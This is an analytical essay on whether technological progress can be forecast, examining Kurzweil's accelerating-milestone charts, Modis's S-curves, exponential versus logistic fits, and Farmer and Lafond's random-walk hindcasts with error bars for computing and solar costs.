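| Humans and chimpanzees diverge | 5.1 million | 2.9 million | 2.7 million |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 1.2 million |
| Invention of agriculture | 19,200 | 8,200 | 10,300 |
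| Renaissance, printing press | 539 | 316 | 290 |
| Radio, cars, aeroplanes | 100 | 50 | 54 |
| DNA structure, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 27 |

The last row on the list is the worst fit. In 24 of the 27 steps, the earlier milestone is between 1.5 and 3 times as old as the later one.

The chart also makes uneven lists of milestones look more regular than they are. The next event has to happen before the present, so the gap after an event can't be longer than that event's age, and no point can lie above the diagonal. A point falls well below the diagonal only if the next event came very soon relative to the first event's age. A gap of 10% of the age puts the point just one power of ten below the diagonal, on a chart that covers about ten powers of ten.

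A list with one event every 370 million years would give a horizontal row of points instead of a sloping line, with all of human history inside the final gap. But nobody chooses milestones that way, and Modis's method favors a slope. He sorts events into time bins that widen geometrically into the past, then treats each cluster as one milestone. Two inventions fifty years apart can count separately if they are recent, but would merge into one if they were a million years old. So some of the even spacing probably comes from the method.

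Change has almost certainly accelerated, at least since people began to farm, and these objections don't disprove it. Other evidence, such as population growth, shows the acceleration. But Kurzweil's chart would look much the same whether history sped up as smoothly as he thinks or list-makers simply left out more milestones from the distant past.

### Why the line ends in the author's present

The last event on the evenly spaced list is ten years old. If the list continued, the next events would be 4.6 years old, 2.2 years old, one year old and so on, with infinitely many before the present. The line therefore converges on whatever date the author counts back from.

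In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kelly imagined Benjamin Franklin (who actually died in 1790) drawing the same chart in 1800 and finding that the Singularity was due that year. Modis's milestones can be used to test this. If the list ends at the Industrial Revolution, which he dates to 1777, and ages are counted back from 1800, the last four gaps between milestones are 52%, 45%, 73% and 93% of the earlier milestone's age. For the full list, counted back from 2000, they are 59%, 55%, 50% and 90%. Franklin's line would have been a little rougher, but it would also have pointed to his own time.

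One answer is to let the data choose the date. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, fitted a curve to the canonical milestones and found

milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t),

where t is the calendar year. The rate becomes infinite in 2029, which is some way beyond the year 2000 from which Modis counted. This looks like a real discovery about history until one works out the same formula for the invented list. There the rate is one event per gap, or 1/(0.54 × age), which equals about 1.87 divided by the years before the present. The two formulas are nearly the same apart from the end date, and only the last few milestones can settle that. Counting from 2029 instead of 2000 makes the Renaissance about 5% older, and makes no visible difference to the Cambrian explosion.

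Bellina and colleagues suggest a mechanism for the acceleration, which Kurzweil's chart lacks. New things often come from combining old ones, and the number of possible combinations grows explosively as the stock of things grows. But they warn against taking the infinity in their model literally, because it appears only when they treat milestones as a continuous flow. When events arrive one at a time, as real ones do, growth in the model is still explosive but never reaches infinity at a finite date. They also say their fitted values can't support long-term predictions.

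Some predictions of convergence lie well beyond their author's lifetime. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction in 1904. By 1909 he expected technological progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams started from a measured quantity, so the artefact doesn't explain his date. He made an ordinary error in extending a trend for a century.

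The artefact also does not rule out an imminent dramatic change, but the chart provides no evidence for one. In early 2026, after Kelly republished his essay, a commenter argued that the rate of change was never the important part. The commenter said a society's rules might shift suddenly even while the underlying trend stays smooth, as water freezes while its temperature falls steadily. Kelly agreed, and said such a shift could come any day.

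### Schmidhuber on how people remember

The AI researcher Schmidhuber suggests in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that so many list-makers may space their events this way because of how human memory works. Perhaps people and their history books give the same amount of space to each interval of the past, while the intervals double in length as they go further back. The period between two and four lifetimes ago would then get about as much space as the period between four and eight lifetimes ago. Important events would seem to speed up towards the present in every age, which might explain why there have always been many prophets.

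Schmidhuber made his own list of milestones by counting back from 2040 in lifetimes of 80 years. He found that the main chapters of human history fitted a series in which each interval is half the previous one. The series starts with modern humans spreading out of Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040, followed by the bow and arrow at 256, agriculture at 128 and writing at 64. He puts the error in each date at not much more than 10%. But he advises readers to be sceptical of the list, because he was born in 1963, would like to see the end of the series, and might be finding the patterns he hopes for.

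He also imagines what a historian might have written in 1525. Printing reached Europe around 1444, Columbus reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation began about 24 years after that. If the intervals keep halving, they add up to 96 years (48 + 24 + 12 and so on), so history should converge in 1540.

Schmidhuber suggests this but offers no measurements to support it. Someone could test it by collecting histories written in, say, 1600, 1750 and 1900, and checking whether their main events thin out in the same way when counted back from the year of writing. If they do, the straight line mostly reflects how historians record the past. Another possible explanation is that older events leave fewer traces. An invention from 50,000 years ago may be missing from the lists because nothing of it survived.

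### Armstrong's test for models without causes

The milestone chart is what Armstrong and Sotala call a non-causal model, and it is hard to criticise because it has no mechanism to check. LessWrong's *Counterfactual resiliency* summarises Stuart Armstrong's proposal to test such models by imagining plausible changes to history. A model is flawed if its inputs could have stayed the same while the outcome changed, or if its inputs, and therefore its prediction, could have changed while the outcome stayed the same.

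Armstrong's toy example is a theory that the West was bound to dominate the world four centuries after Martin Luther published his theses in 1517. If a huge asteroid had then landed in the English Channel, the theory's input would have been the same, but the West would not have dominated the world. Or if a similar monk had protested in 1217 and been ignored, and later history had gone on much as it did, the theory would have predicted Western dominance in 1617. A defender could reply that the theory assumed a world with printing presses and without asteroids. Armstrong would welcome that reply because it makes the hidden assumptions explicit.

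In his judgment, Kurzweil's law fails the test. It draws on the whole of evolution, and a different climate, different continents or a few more asteroid impacts could have changed the dates of its milestones enormously. The eruption of the Toba volcano, tens of thousands of years ago, might have killed every human. It is hard to see why the timing of such accidents should help predict when people will build an intelligent machine.

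The artefact makes the problem worse, because if list-makers in those other histories also spaced their events evenly on a logarithmic scale, they would draw the same straight line to their own present. A civilisation ten years away from intelligent machines would then have the same chart as one a thousand years away.

The economist Robin Hanson's model is no more convincing. He extrapolates from the intervals between the rise of hunting, farming and industry to predict a new era of growth about three centuries after the Industrial Revolution, probably driven by machine copies of human brains. Armstrong replies that farming could have come much earlier with better crops and more animals to domesticate. He adds that if humans had descended from a hibernating species, their brains might have been so easy to preserve and scan that the copies could have arrived in the 1960s.

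Moore's law holds up much better. Armstrong imagined that silicon was scarce, that Intel went bankrupt early, or that nobody discovered how to print circuits with light. None of these would clearly have stopped the trend, which has already survived several changes in hardware and in what people use computers for.

Commenters on Armstrong's post raised several objections. One thought he had been too lenient with Moore's law, since an asteroid impact in 1985 or a worldwide conversion to Amish principles would have ended it. Armstrong replied that he considers only the kinds of shock that occurred during the period a model covers. Kurzweil's model covers billions of years that included many impacts and extinctions, so Armstrong thought it fair to imagine one more. The history of Moore's law includes recessions, which don't seem to have affected it. He conceded that a global communist takeover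 might have, in which case the law should begin with "in a market economy".

Another commenter thought the test measured only sample size. Luther gives the theory one case and Hanson has about four, but Moore's law had been through around 25 doublings. This seems partly right, but sample size can't be the only factor, because Kurzweil has 28 milestones and still fails the test.

The most serious objection to Armstrong's test is that it depends on someone's judgment of what is plausible. People can easily imagine things that turn out to be impossible, and a hidden cause may make history less flexible than it looks. For example, Armstrong treats the date of farming as an accident, but people invented farming independently in at least seven places within a few thousand years, perhaps because the last ice age had just ended. A commenter objected in a similar way to his suggestion that ancient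 Greece might have industrialised. The Greeks knew the principle of the steam turbine, but an engine had to compete with animals walking in a circle, which used far less fuel. Armstrong himself calls the test informal and subjective, so it is probably better for exposing a model's assumptions than for deciding whether the model is right.

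## Whether an exponential can be told from an S-curve

Kurzweil's data on the price of computing are measurements, so the complaints about hand-picked milestones mostly don't apply to them. But critics can still ask whether the points lie on an exponential or on the lower part of an S-curve, also called a sigmoid. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who criticises Kurzweil's optimism in *The Singularity Is Far*, grants that Kurzweil knows "every exponential is just a sigmoid (or some other curve) in disguise". Kurzweil expects the bend to come after the Singularity. So the dispute is about how far away the ceiling is, and whether anyone can tell from the data.

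### What a high R² shows

Kurzweil's charts show R², the share of the variation in the data that the fitted line accounts for. An R² of 1 means a perfect fit. A straight line on a logarithmic chart is an exponential, so an R² of 0.98 or 0.99 looks like strong evidence of exponential growth.

Modis rightly objected in his 2006 review that a close exponential fit doesn't show that growth is exponential rather than S-shaped. The S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 in the first section's table is already halfway to its ceiling by step 10. Yet a straight line fitted to the logarithms of its values from steps 0 to 10 has an R² of 0.996. Extended to step 20, the line reaches nearly 400,000, while the S-curve never passes 1,000. Almost any smoothly rising series would give a similar R², because most of the variation comes from later values being higher.

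The energy efficiency of computers followed a similar pattern. New Space Economy's *The Long Tug of War Between Computing Power and Energy* (2026) describes Koomey's law, by which the number of calculations per unit of energy doubled about every 1.57 years from the 1950s. The correlation was above 98% over half a century. Koomey later found that after 2000 the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years, which reduces the improvement over a decade from 83-fold to 14-fold.

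Charts of long-run trends are especially bad at showing recent changes. AI Impacts' *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow* suggests that each point on such a chart could be wrong by up to three powers of ten without obscuring the overall trend, which spans ten or fifteen. Errors that large could hide half a power of ten of progress in the last few years, where a bend would first appear.

The usual tests of a fit also assume that each year's error is independent of the previous year's. This is rarely true of economic and technological data, because good years tend to follow good years. If four-fifths of each year's deviation carries over to the next, 81 years of data give an estimate of the average only about as precise as nine independent years would. A slow drift away from the trend and back can then look like a real change of direction.

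### Modis's fit to US GDP

*Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) compares logistic and exponential fits to US GDP using a different statistic, chi-square. Chi-square scales each gap between the curve and the data by the expected error, then adds up the squares, so a lower score means a better fit. The logistic scored 1,112 and the exponential 3,250. Kurzweil had drawn the same series as a straight band on a logarithmic chart, with a correlation close to 1. Modis thinks the band was wide enough to hide a gentle curve.

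The logistic can never fit worse than the exponential, because an exponential is a logistic with an infinitely high ceiling. The logistic's one extra parameter wouldn't alone explain such a large gap, since with independent errors an extra parameter usually lowers chi-square by only about 1. But the errors in GDP are strongly dependent. The Depression kept output low for years. The American economy was still recovering from the 2008 crisis when Modis's data ended, and a slump at the end of a series looks just like the approach to a ceiling.

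Both scores are also oddly high. There are about eighty annual figures, so a curve that misses them only by the expected errors should score around eighty. Either both curves fit badly or Modis assumed errors that were much too small. His result is decent evidence that US growth hasn't been a plain exponential, but much weaker evidence that it is heading for a particular ceiling.

### How late the two curves part

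The size of the gap between an S-curve and its matching exponential follows from the formula for the logistic:

X = M / (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α is the initial growth rate. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is negligible, so X is almost equal to the exponential E = M × e^(α(t − t₀)).

Now let p be the share of the ceiling reached so far, so that p = X/M. Rearranging the first formula gives e^(α(t − t₀)) = p/(1 − p). The exponential is therefore E = M × p/(1 − p) = X/(1 − p), and it exceeds the S-curve by

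(E − X)/X = p/(1 − p).

If the data scatter by 10% around the trend, an exponential and an S-curve look alike until p/(1 − p) = 0.1, where p, the fraction of the ceiling reached, is about 9%. The table shows the same calculation for other amounts of scatter, and its last column lists the time in units of the trend's original doubling time.

| Scatter in the data | Share of the ceiling when the gap is that large | Ceiling as a multiple of the current level | Doubling times until the midpoint |
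|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 21 | 4.3 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 11 | 3.3 |
| 25% | 20% | 5 | 2 |
| 50% | 33% | 3 | 1 |
| 100% | 50% | 2 | 0 |

If a technology doubles every two years and its data scatter by 10%, the gap between an exponential and an S-curve becomes noticeable less than seven years before growth has slowed to half its original rate, which is little help to someone forecasting forty years ahead.

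Modis prints a longer version of this table and picks a 15% gap as the point where nobody could confuse the curves, which corresponds to 13% of the ceiling. (He describes the gaps as fractions of the ceiling, but they are fractions of the S-curve's current level.)

In practice, the 9% figure could be too high or too low. A forecaster with many independent measurements can average out some of the noise and spot the bend earlier. But the forecaster doesn't know the matching exponential in advance and has to fit one to the data. The fitted curve can tilt slightly and absorb part of the gap, which makes the bend harder to spot. Modis found that an exponential fits cumulative US oil production about as well as a logistic from 1859 to 1951, by which time production had reached around 20% of its ceiling.

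Estimates of the ceiling are even less reliable. Modis estimated from twentieth-century data that the world population would level off at about 9 billion. When he fitted an S-curve to the population since the time of Christ, he got 1,750 billion by the year 2700. He gives the second figure an error of up to 75% and says that forecasts for 2700 are closer to fiction than to science. Still, the two ceilings differ by a factor of almost 200 only because he used different periods of history.

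### Why an exponential has no knee

An exponential curve has no "knee" where growth becomes explosive, although Kurzweil often says that we are near one. Multiplying y = 2^t by 8 gives y = 2^(t+3), which is the same curve moved three steps earlier. Stretching the vertical axis is therefore equivalent to sliding the curve sideways, and any segment is a scaled copy of any other of equal duration. When Modis drew one exponential on four different vertical scales, the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7.

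People who talk about a curve's knee may mean something sensible, such as the moment when a technology begins to affect most people's lives. But that moment depends on how people use the technology, so the curve doesn't show when it occurs.

Oddly, Modis then uses the knee himself. He picks plausible knees for US oil, world population and Moore's law, and in his 2012 examples they fall at 7% to 13% of the ceiling. Since Kurzweil thinks we are at the knee now, Modis concludes that at most about a fourteenfold increase remains. In 2006 he had placed the knees differently and got a range of 3% to 28%. He allowed for growth by a factor of 100 beyond the level expected for 2045, and argued that computers would never reach 10^25 calculations per second, whereas Kurzweil was talking about 10^50.

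Modis himself points out that where a curve's knee appears depends on the observer, which undermines most of this argument. He also had to assume the ceiling for Moore's law, because the chips hadn't reached it.

### Whether the growth rate itself is rising

Kurzweil's bolder claim is that growth is double exponential, meaning that the doubling time keeps shrinking. Modis noticed that Kurzweil finds this pattern only when he divides by price, as in calculations per second per $1,000, and suspects that it comes from dividing one S-curve by another. Suppose performance grows by 20% a year (continuously compounded), while the price stays flat at first and later falls by 30% a year. Performance per dollar then grows by 20% a year early on and by 50% a year later. A forecaster could mistake the rising growth rate during the changeover for a double exponential, but the rate stops rising at 50%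 and falls once performance nears its ceiling. This could well explain Kurzweil's pattern, though Modis doesn't fit the two S-curves to show that it does.

A single early point can also bend a fitted curve. For example, a technology's performance might double every two years from 1960 to 2000, while a machine from 1920 was only 32 times worse than the 1960 model. On a logarithmic chart, a parabola through the 1920, 1960 and 2000 machines curves upwards. By 2040 it is about 33,000 times higher than the straight line through the last two. The parabola misses the 1980 machine by a factor of nearly four, but that gap is hard to see on a chart covering more than seven powers of ten.

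Kurzweil's chart is vulnerable to this problem because it begins in 1900, when computing was improving very slowly. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus collected 235 observations of the cost of computing, from manual arithmetic to the machines of 2006. He tested for a break in the trend and found that 1944 was the most likely year, though neighbouring years fit almost as well. He also estimated a separate rate for each decade after the war. The halving times below are calculated from his continuously compounded rates.

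| Period | Yearly fall in the cost of computing | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | over a century |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years |

In a double exponential, the halving time would shrink steadily. Here it lengthened for forty years after the war and then dropped sharply. Only the speed-ups of 1945 and 1985 were highly significant, and Nordhaus couldn't explain the slower progress between them. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing*, Sandberg and Bostrom found a similar pattern, with slower growth in the 1970s and 1980s followed by a recovery. Kurzweil was right that computing improved faster at the end of the century than in the middle, but these figures look more like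 two jumps than a smooth acceleration.

The best statistical support for Kurzweil is *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, by Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011). They studied data storage, bandwidth and computing speed, along with the cost-adjusted version of each. Five of these six series go back to the nineteenth century. They kept only the record-setting machines and, unlike Kurzweil, allowed for errors that persist from one year to the next. They fitted a family of curves that could grow exponentially, more slowly, or faster. All six series grew faster than exponentially, and the difference was statistically significant.

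This is a real point against the S-curve side, because the same family of curves could have picked up a slowdown and didn't. It doesn't establish the double exponential, though. Nagy and colleagues compared three kinds of accelerating curve:

- a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date
- two plain exponentials joined at a break, the second steeper than the first
- Kurzweil's double exponential.

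The curves were scored with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The joined exponentials did best on five of the six measures and the double exponential came third overall, but the scores were too close for a firm ranking.

The choice of curve greatly affects the forecast. If growth sped up once, around 1944, and then settled at a new constant rate, a single exponential is wrong for the whole period, but there is no reason to expect further acceleration. A hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date, so it must fail at some point, since no machine can be infinitely fast. Nagy and colleagues found the errors on that date too large for it to be useful. They also warn that a curve that fits past data well may predict the future badly.

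*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends Nordhaus's work to 2022 and finds a slowdown. It gives rates in powers of ten, converted here to halving times. For ordinary processors, the cost of computing halved every 1.5 years from 2000 to 2005, every 3.4 years from 2005 to 2015, and every 21 years after 2015. The last figure is an average over four benchmarks; the cost rose on one of them and halved about every six years on the most favourable. Graphics chips, which now do most AI work, did better, but their halving time also lengthened, from 2.1 years before 2015 to 3.7 years after.

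These are much slower than the sixteen months Kurzweil reports, probably in large part because he plots the best machine available while Coyle and Hampton follow the average trend. The slowdown is hard to date even in hindsight. The working paper puts it in the mid-2010s, while the journal version, *21st century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023), puts it at 2010.

### How Modis's own forecasts turned out

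Like Kurzweil's exponentials, the S-curves that Modis offered instead should be tested against later data. He made one early forecast in the late 1980s, when some people feared that AIDS would threaten human survival. He fitted an S-curve to the disease's share of all US deaths, using data up to 1988, and predicted that the share would level off at 2.3% in the 1990s, which it did.

Modis's forecast for the internet failed badly. In his 2012 chapter, he declared the internet rush over, at least for now. He thought use in the United States had already reached its ceiling, at 72% of the population, and use outside the United States and the European Union would rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% within ten years. ITU (2026), the UN's telecommunications agency, estimates that 6.3 billion people are now online, or 76% of the world. Even if everyone in the United States and the EU were online, about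 73% of everyone else would have to be as well. Voronoi (2025), a data-graphics site, puts use in high-income countries as a group at 94%, which is the nearest comparison for the American ceiling. Africa, at 36%, is the only region near the 33% ceiling.

Modis expected a decade of slow growth before growth resumed on a new S-curve. That makes the forecast hard to refute, because a follower of the method can always say that the next S-curve has begun. Modis wanted to use the ceiling for long-range forecasting, but it is no use for that if it lasts only until the next curve starts.

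Modis predicted that American GDP growth would slow progressively from 2013. If growth was 2% a year at the midpoint of the S-curve, the logistic formula gives about 1.5% twelve years later. The economy grew by roughly 1.8% a year after inflation between 2000 and 2012, and by roughly 2.4% a year between 2012 and 2024. The later period includes a recovery and a pandemic, so it is a weak test. Growth was nearer 3.5% a year in the second half of the twentieth century, so Modis can point to a long-run slowdown, but it did not happen when he predicted.

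Transistor counts are a clearer miss. Modis expected the number on a microprocessor to rise by less than a factor of eight and to reach its ceiling by the late 2020s. He cited Intel's forthcoming Poulson chip as evidence for the S-curve. Poulson came out in 2012 with 3.1 billion transistors. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop chip from 2023, has 92 billion, about thirty times as many. That works out at one doubling every 2.2 years, only slightly slower than Moore's law. (Modis tracked Intel's chips, and Apple's includes a large graphics processor, so the comparison is a little generous to Moore's law.)

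Modis's S-curve for the milestones of history predicted the next one in 2033. He now counts the arrival of AI as a milestone, and it came ten years earlier than that, so the S-curve missed by somewhat less than the exponential did.

### Whether a series of S-curves also levels off

Kurzweil argues that when one technology reaches its limit, a new one takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. The investor Steve Jurvetson makes the same argument in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), adding that neither the Depression nor the world wars meaningfully changed the long-term trend.

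Modis replies that the series of S-curves as a whole follows a larger S-curve, called an envelope, which also levels off. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In both cases, the individual waves and the overall total followed S-curves.

He is surely right, as Kurzweil agrees, that the growth of computing must end somewhere. But people can work out the ceilings in his two examples without fitting a curve, since there are only so many stable elements and Italy has room for only so many railways. Someone who has only the data for computing faces the same p/(1 − p) problem with the envelope as with any other S-curve, and can't see its ceiling until growth is well on the way there.

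Modis proposes a way round this. In his model, the successive S-curves last longest around the middle of the envelope and get shorter towards the end, so the length of each product's life shows how much growth is left. If computer models are replaced three times as often as they used to be, the technology is about 87% exhausted. Modis applied this to Microsoft Windows. Windows XP had lasted longest before its successor arrived, Vista lasted 57% as long, and Windows 7 looked likely to last 53% as long. He concluded that Windows was between 69% and 80% exhausted and would reach its limit by the late 2020s. Microsoft then waited more than six years between Windows 10 and Windows 11, longer than it had waited to replace XP.

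## Extrapolation with measured forecast errors

A forecaster usually can't tell from a technology's own data when its growth will slow, but can measure how far off extrapolations for other technologies have been. Forecasters call this hindcasting. They take, say, the price of a chemical up to 1960, extend the trend to 1970, and compare the result with the actual 1970 price. After a few thousand such comparisons, they know how large the errors tend to be for each number of years ahead, including errors caused by slowdowns, shortages and lucky discoveries.

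*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) makes the best-developed case for this approach. Farmer and Lafond agree with Kurzweil that long-term trends are often steady enough to extend, even though nobody can foresee individual inventions. But they think a single predicted number has little value unless it is very accurate, so they attach a probability to each range of outcomes. Their method is about as passive as forecasting can be, since it uses only past costs.

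### A random walk with a trend

Farmer and Lafond start from Moore's law in its general form, in which the cost of a technology falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. Forecasters usually fit this by drawing the best straight line through the logarithm of cost, which treats any departure from the line as temporary. Farmer and Lafond assume instead that departures last. Each year's cost starts from the previous year's, moves with the trend, and then receives a random shock:

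y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change in y (negative if the technology is getting cheaper), and n is the shock. The yearly volatility, K, is the standard deviation of the shocks. Statisticians call this model a random walk with drift. If a silicon shortage makes solar panels 20% more expensive this year, the forecast for every later year also rises by 20%.

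The size of the forecast error follows in a few steps:

1. The forecaster estimates the trend by averaging the last m yearly changes. This average depends only on the first and last costs: (y_t − y_(t−m))/m.
2. The forecaster extends that trend τ years from the latest cost.
3. During those years τ new shocks arrive. If they are independent, their variances add up to K²τ.
4. The estimated trend is also slightly wrong, because it averages only m past shocks. Its variance is K²/m. Over τ years the mistake grows in proportion to τ, which makes its variance K²τ²/m.
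5. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add:

error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m).

The two parts are equal when τ = m, that is, when the forecast horizon is as long as the period covered by the data. With 20 years of data, most of the variance in a 10-year forecast comes from future shocks, but two-thirds of the variance in a 40-year forecast comes from uncertainty about the trend.

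### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, mostly from a database that the Santa Fe Institute built from published studies. They dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, which left 53. They classed 39 of these as chemical industry technologies, including metals such as aluminium. The others include transistors, DNA sequencing, wind turbines and Japanese beer.

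They then made every forecast the data allowed, each time using only the previous six years of costs. This produced 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 had horizons of 20 years or less. To compare errors between more and less volatile technologies, they divided each error by that technology's estimated K.

The errors grew with distance much as the formula says, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. Farmer and Lafond blame autocorrelation, the same dependence between neighbouring years that complicates Modis's GDP fit. They allowed part of each shock to carry over into the next year:

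n_t = v_t + θ × v_(t−1)

where v is a fresh, independent shock and θ is the share that carries over. A value of θ = 0.63 matched the observed errors well at nearly every distance up to 20 years. Over long periods it multiplies the error variance by roughly (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²) = 1.9, and so the typical error by about 1.4.

This correction is open to some doubt. When Farmer and Lafond estimated θ from each technology's own history, the average was about 0.25, which they rejected because it implied errors that were too small. They chose 0.63 because it fitted the forecast errors, so it may be making up for other faults in the model, such as trends that change over time. Still, this single value fits the errors of more than 6,000 forecasts at 20 different distances, which it could easily have failed to do.

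They also tested whether older data improve the forecasts by lengthening the data window from 4 years to 16. The errors shrank about as much as they would if trends stayed constant. This is decent evidence against the view that technological trends change too often to be worth extending, at least over the periods they could test.

### A forty-year forecast with error bars

Take a product whose cost has been falling by about 10% a year, with K = 0.15, and a forecaster who has 20 yearly changes to work with. The rate and volatility are close to those of solar panels. Ten years ahead, one standard deviation of the error is

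0.15 × √(10 + 10²/20) = 0.15 × √15 ≈ 0.58.

Because y is a logarithm, this is a factor of e^0.58 ≈ 1.8. The cost has about a two-in-three chance of falling between the central forecast divided by 1.8 and that forecast multiplied by 1.8. The table repeats the calculation for longer periods, without the correction for autocorrelation.

| Years ahead | Central forecast for a product that costs $100 now | One standard deviation, as a factor | 95% range, as a factor either way | One standard deviation, in years |
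|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $37 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 6 |
| 20 | $14 | 2.6 | 7.3 | 9 |
| 40 | $1.83 | 5.2 | 31 | 16 |

The forecaster has to estimate K from the same 20 changes, so the 95% range extends 2.09 standard deviations each way instead of the usual 1.96. At 40 years this raises the factor from 25 to 31, and the product might cost anything from 6 cents to $57. Even the top of that range is well below today's price, so the forecast still points to a large fall in price, but it would be of little use to someone planning a factory.

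The last column converts the error in cost into an error in time by dividing it by the yearly decline. At 40 years, one standard deviation is 1.64/0.10, or roughly 16 years. Suppose that in 2005 someone had defined a milestone as the year in which this product would cost $1.83, and had predicted it for 2045. A more honest forecast would have been "2045, give or take 16 years." That range should extend further on the late side than on the early side, because the errors keep growing after 2045. The edges of the one-standard-deviation range reach $1.83 in about 2033 and 2070, and those of the 95% range reach it in 2025 and around 2160.

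Autocorrelation widens all of these ranges. With θ = 0.63, one standard deviation at 40 years is a factor of about 9 in cost, or 22 years.

Forecasts of when computing hardware will reach a given price have much smaller errors. In Farmer and Lafond's data, transistor prices fell by about 39% a year with K = 0.24. The shocks were larger than in the example, but prices fell so fast that a given error in price corresponds to a much smaller error in time. With 37 yearly changes, one standard deviation at 40 years is only about four and a half years, or six with the correction. This supports Kurzweil's claim that he can date the price of computing fairly closely, so long as the trend continues. The error range for any date for human-level AI should also include the uncertainty in his choice of the price at which machines match the brain and in the time needed for software.

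The forty-year figures are also extrapolations, because only one of the 53 series, the one for American milk, is long enough to test a forecast that far ahead. Farmer and Lafond found that including the longest forecasts made little difference to their results, but the forecasts beyond 34 years were all for milk.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

A trend in time leaves out what people do to bring costs down. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft production, proposed that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles:

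cost = B × x^(−w)

where x is the total number of units made so far, B is a constant and w measures how fast costs fall. For solar panels w is about 0.38, so each doubling multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.38) ≈ 0.77, a fall of 23%. People often explain Wright's law as learning by doing, since manufacturers find better methods as they make more.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared Moore's law, Wright's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies, using 10 to 39 years of data for each. Wright's law forecast best, and Moore's law was almost as accurate, with somewhat larger errors over long horizons. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. One formula, which combined time and cumulative production, fitted past costs well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues left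 it out of the final comparison.

A result that the economist Devendra Sahal gave in 1979 explains the near tie. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate g and cost falls exponentially at a rate r, cost also falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, with exponent w = r/g. Either law can then be derived from the other. Nagy and colleagues found that production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case.

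*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) repeated the comparison on 51 technologies, using the random-walk method to work out how large the errors should be. Wright's law again did only slightly better, even though its forecasts used the true figures for future production, which was a large advantage. Cumulative production is a running total, so it smooths out good and bad years, and on a logarithmic chart it often rises in nearly a straight line over time.

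The two laws give different forecasts when the growth rate of cumulative production changes. In Lafond and colleagues' figures for solar panels, cumulative production grew by about 32% a year on a logarithmic scale. Wright's law gives a yearly fall in cost of 0.38 × 0.32 ≈ 12%, and Moore's law, fitted separately, also gives 12%. If growth in cumulative production dropped to 16%, Wright's law would predict a yearly fall of 6%, while Moore's law would still predict 12%.

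Wright's law forecasts cost for a given amount of production, so an active forecaster who can pay for more production can try to lower the cost, as governments did with solar power. But the hindcasts can't show that this will work. Lafond and colleagues stress that production and cost clearly move together, while the causal link is not established. Cheaper panels attract more buyers, so some of the correlation must come from cost affecting production. If most of it does, a subsidy would lower costs by much less than the curve suggests.

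### Solar forecasts and what happened

Solar panels are the standard example in this work because their price has fallen so far. Farmer and Lafond put the price of a watt of solar capacity at $256 in 1956 (about $1,910 in 2013 dollars) and 82 cents in 2013.

They forecast that the price of solar panels would keep falling by about 10% a year, with roughly a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. For 2025, their formula gives a central forecast of 25 cents a watt in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range from about 5 cents to $1.23.

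In 2025 Chinese manufacturers were exporting panels at roughly 10 cents a watt, or about 7 cents in 2013 dollars. This is within the forecast's error bars but less than a third of the central forecast, which doesn't reach 7 cents until about 2037. Some of that gap is temporary, since many Chinese firms were selling at a loss. American buyers, who faced tariffs, paid between 25 and 30 cents, which is also within the error bars and close to the central forecast.

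The full cost of solar power is harder to forecast. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues expected electricity from household systems to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents. In 2020, electricity from American household systems probably still cost about 12 cents or more, mainly because installation and sales costs had fallen more slowly than panel prices.

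Farmer and Lafond also extended the trend in solar output and found that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They offered this projection only as perspective and gave no error range. It will miss by a wide margin, since solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024 and a smaller share of all energy. They had warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend.

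In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) replace that exponential with an S-curve. They collected growth records for 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that the curves had very similar shapes. A forecaster can therefore use these curves to guess how a young technology will level off, instead of relying on its own early data. In their backtests, the central forecasts were typically within a factor of two, even when a technology had reached only 5% of its eventual level and the forecast ran for decades.

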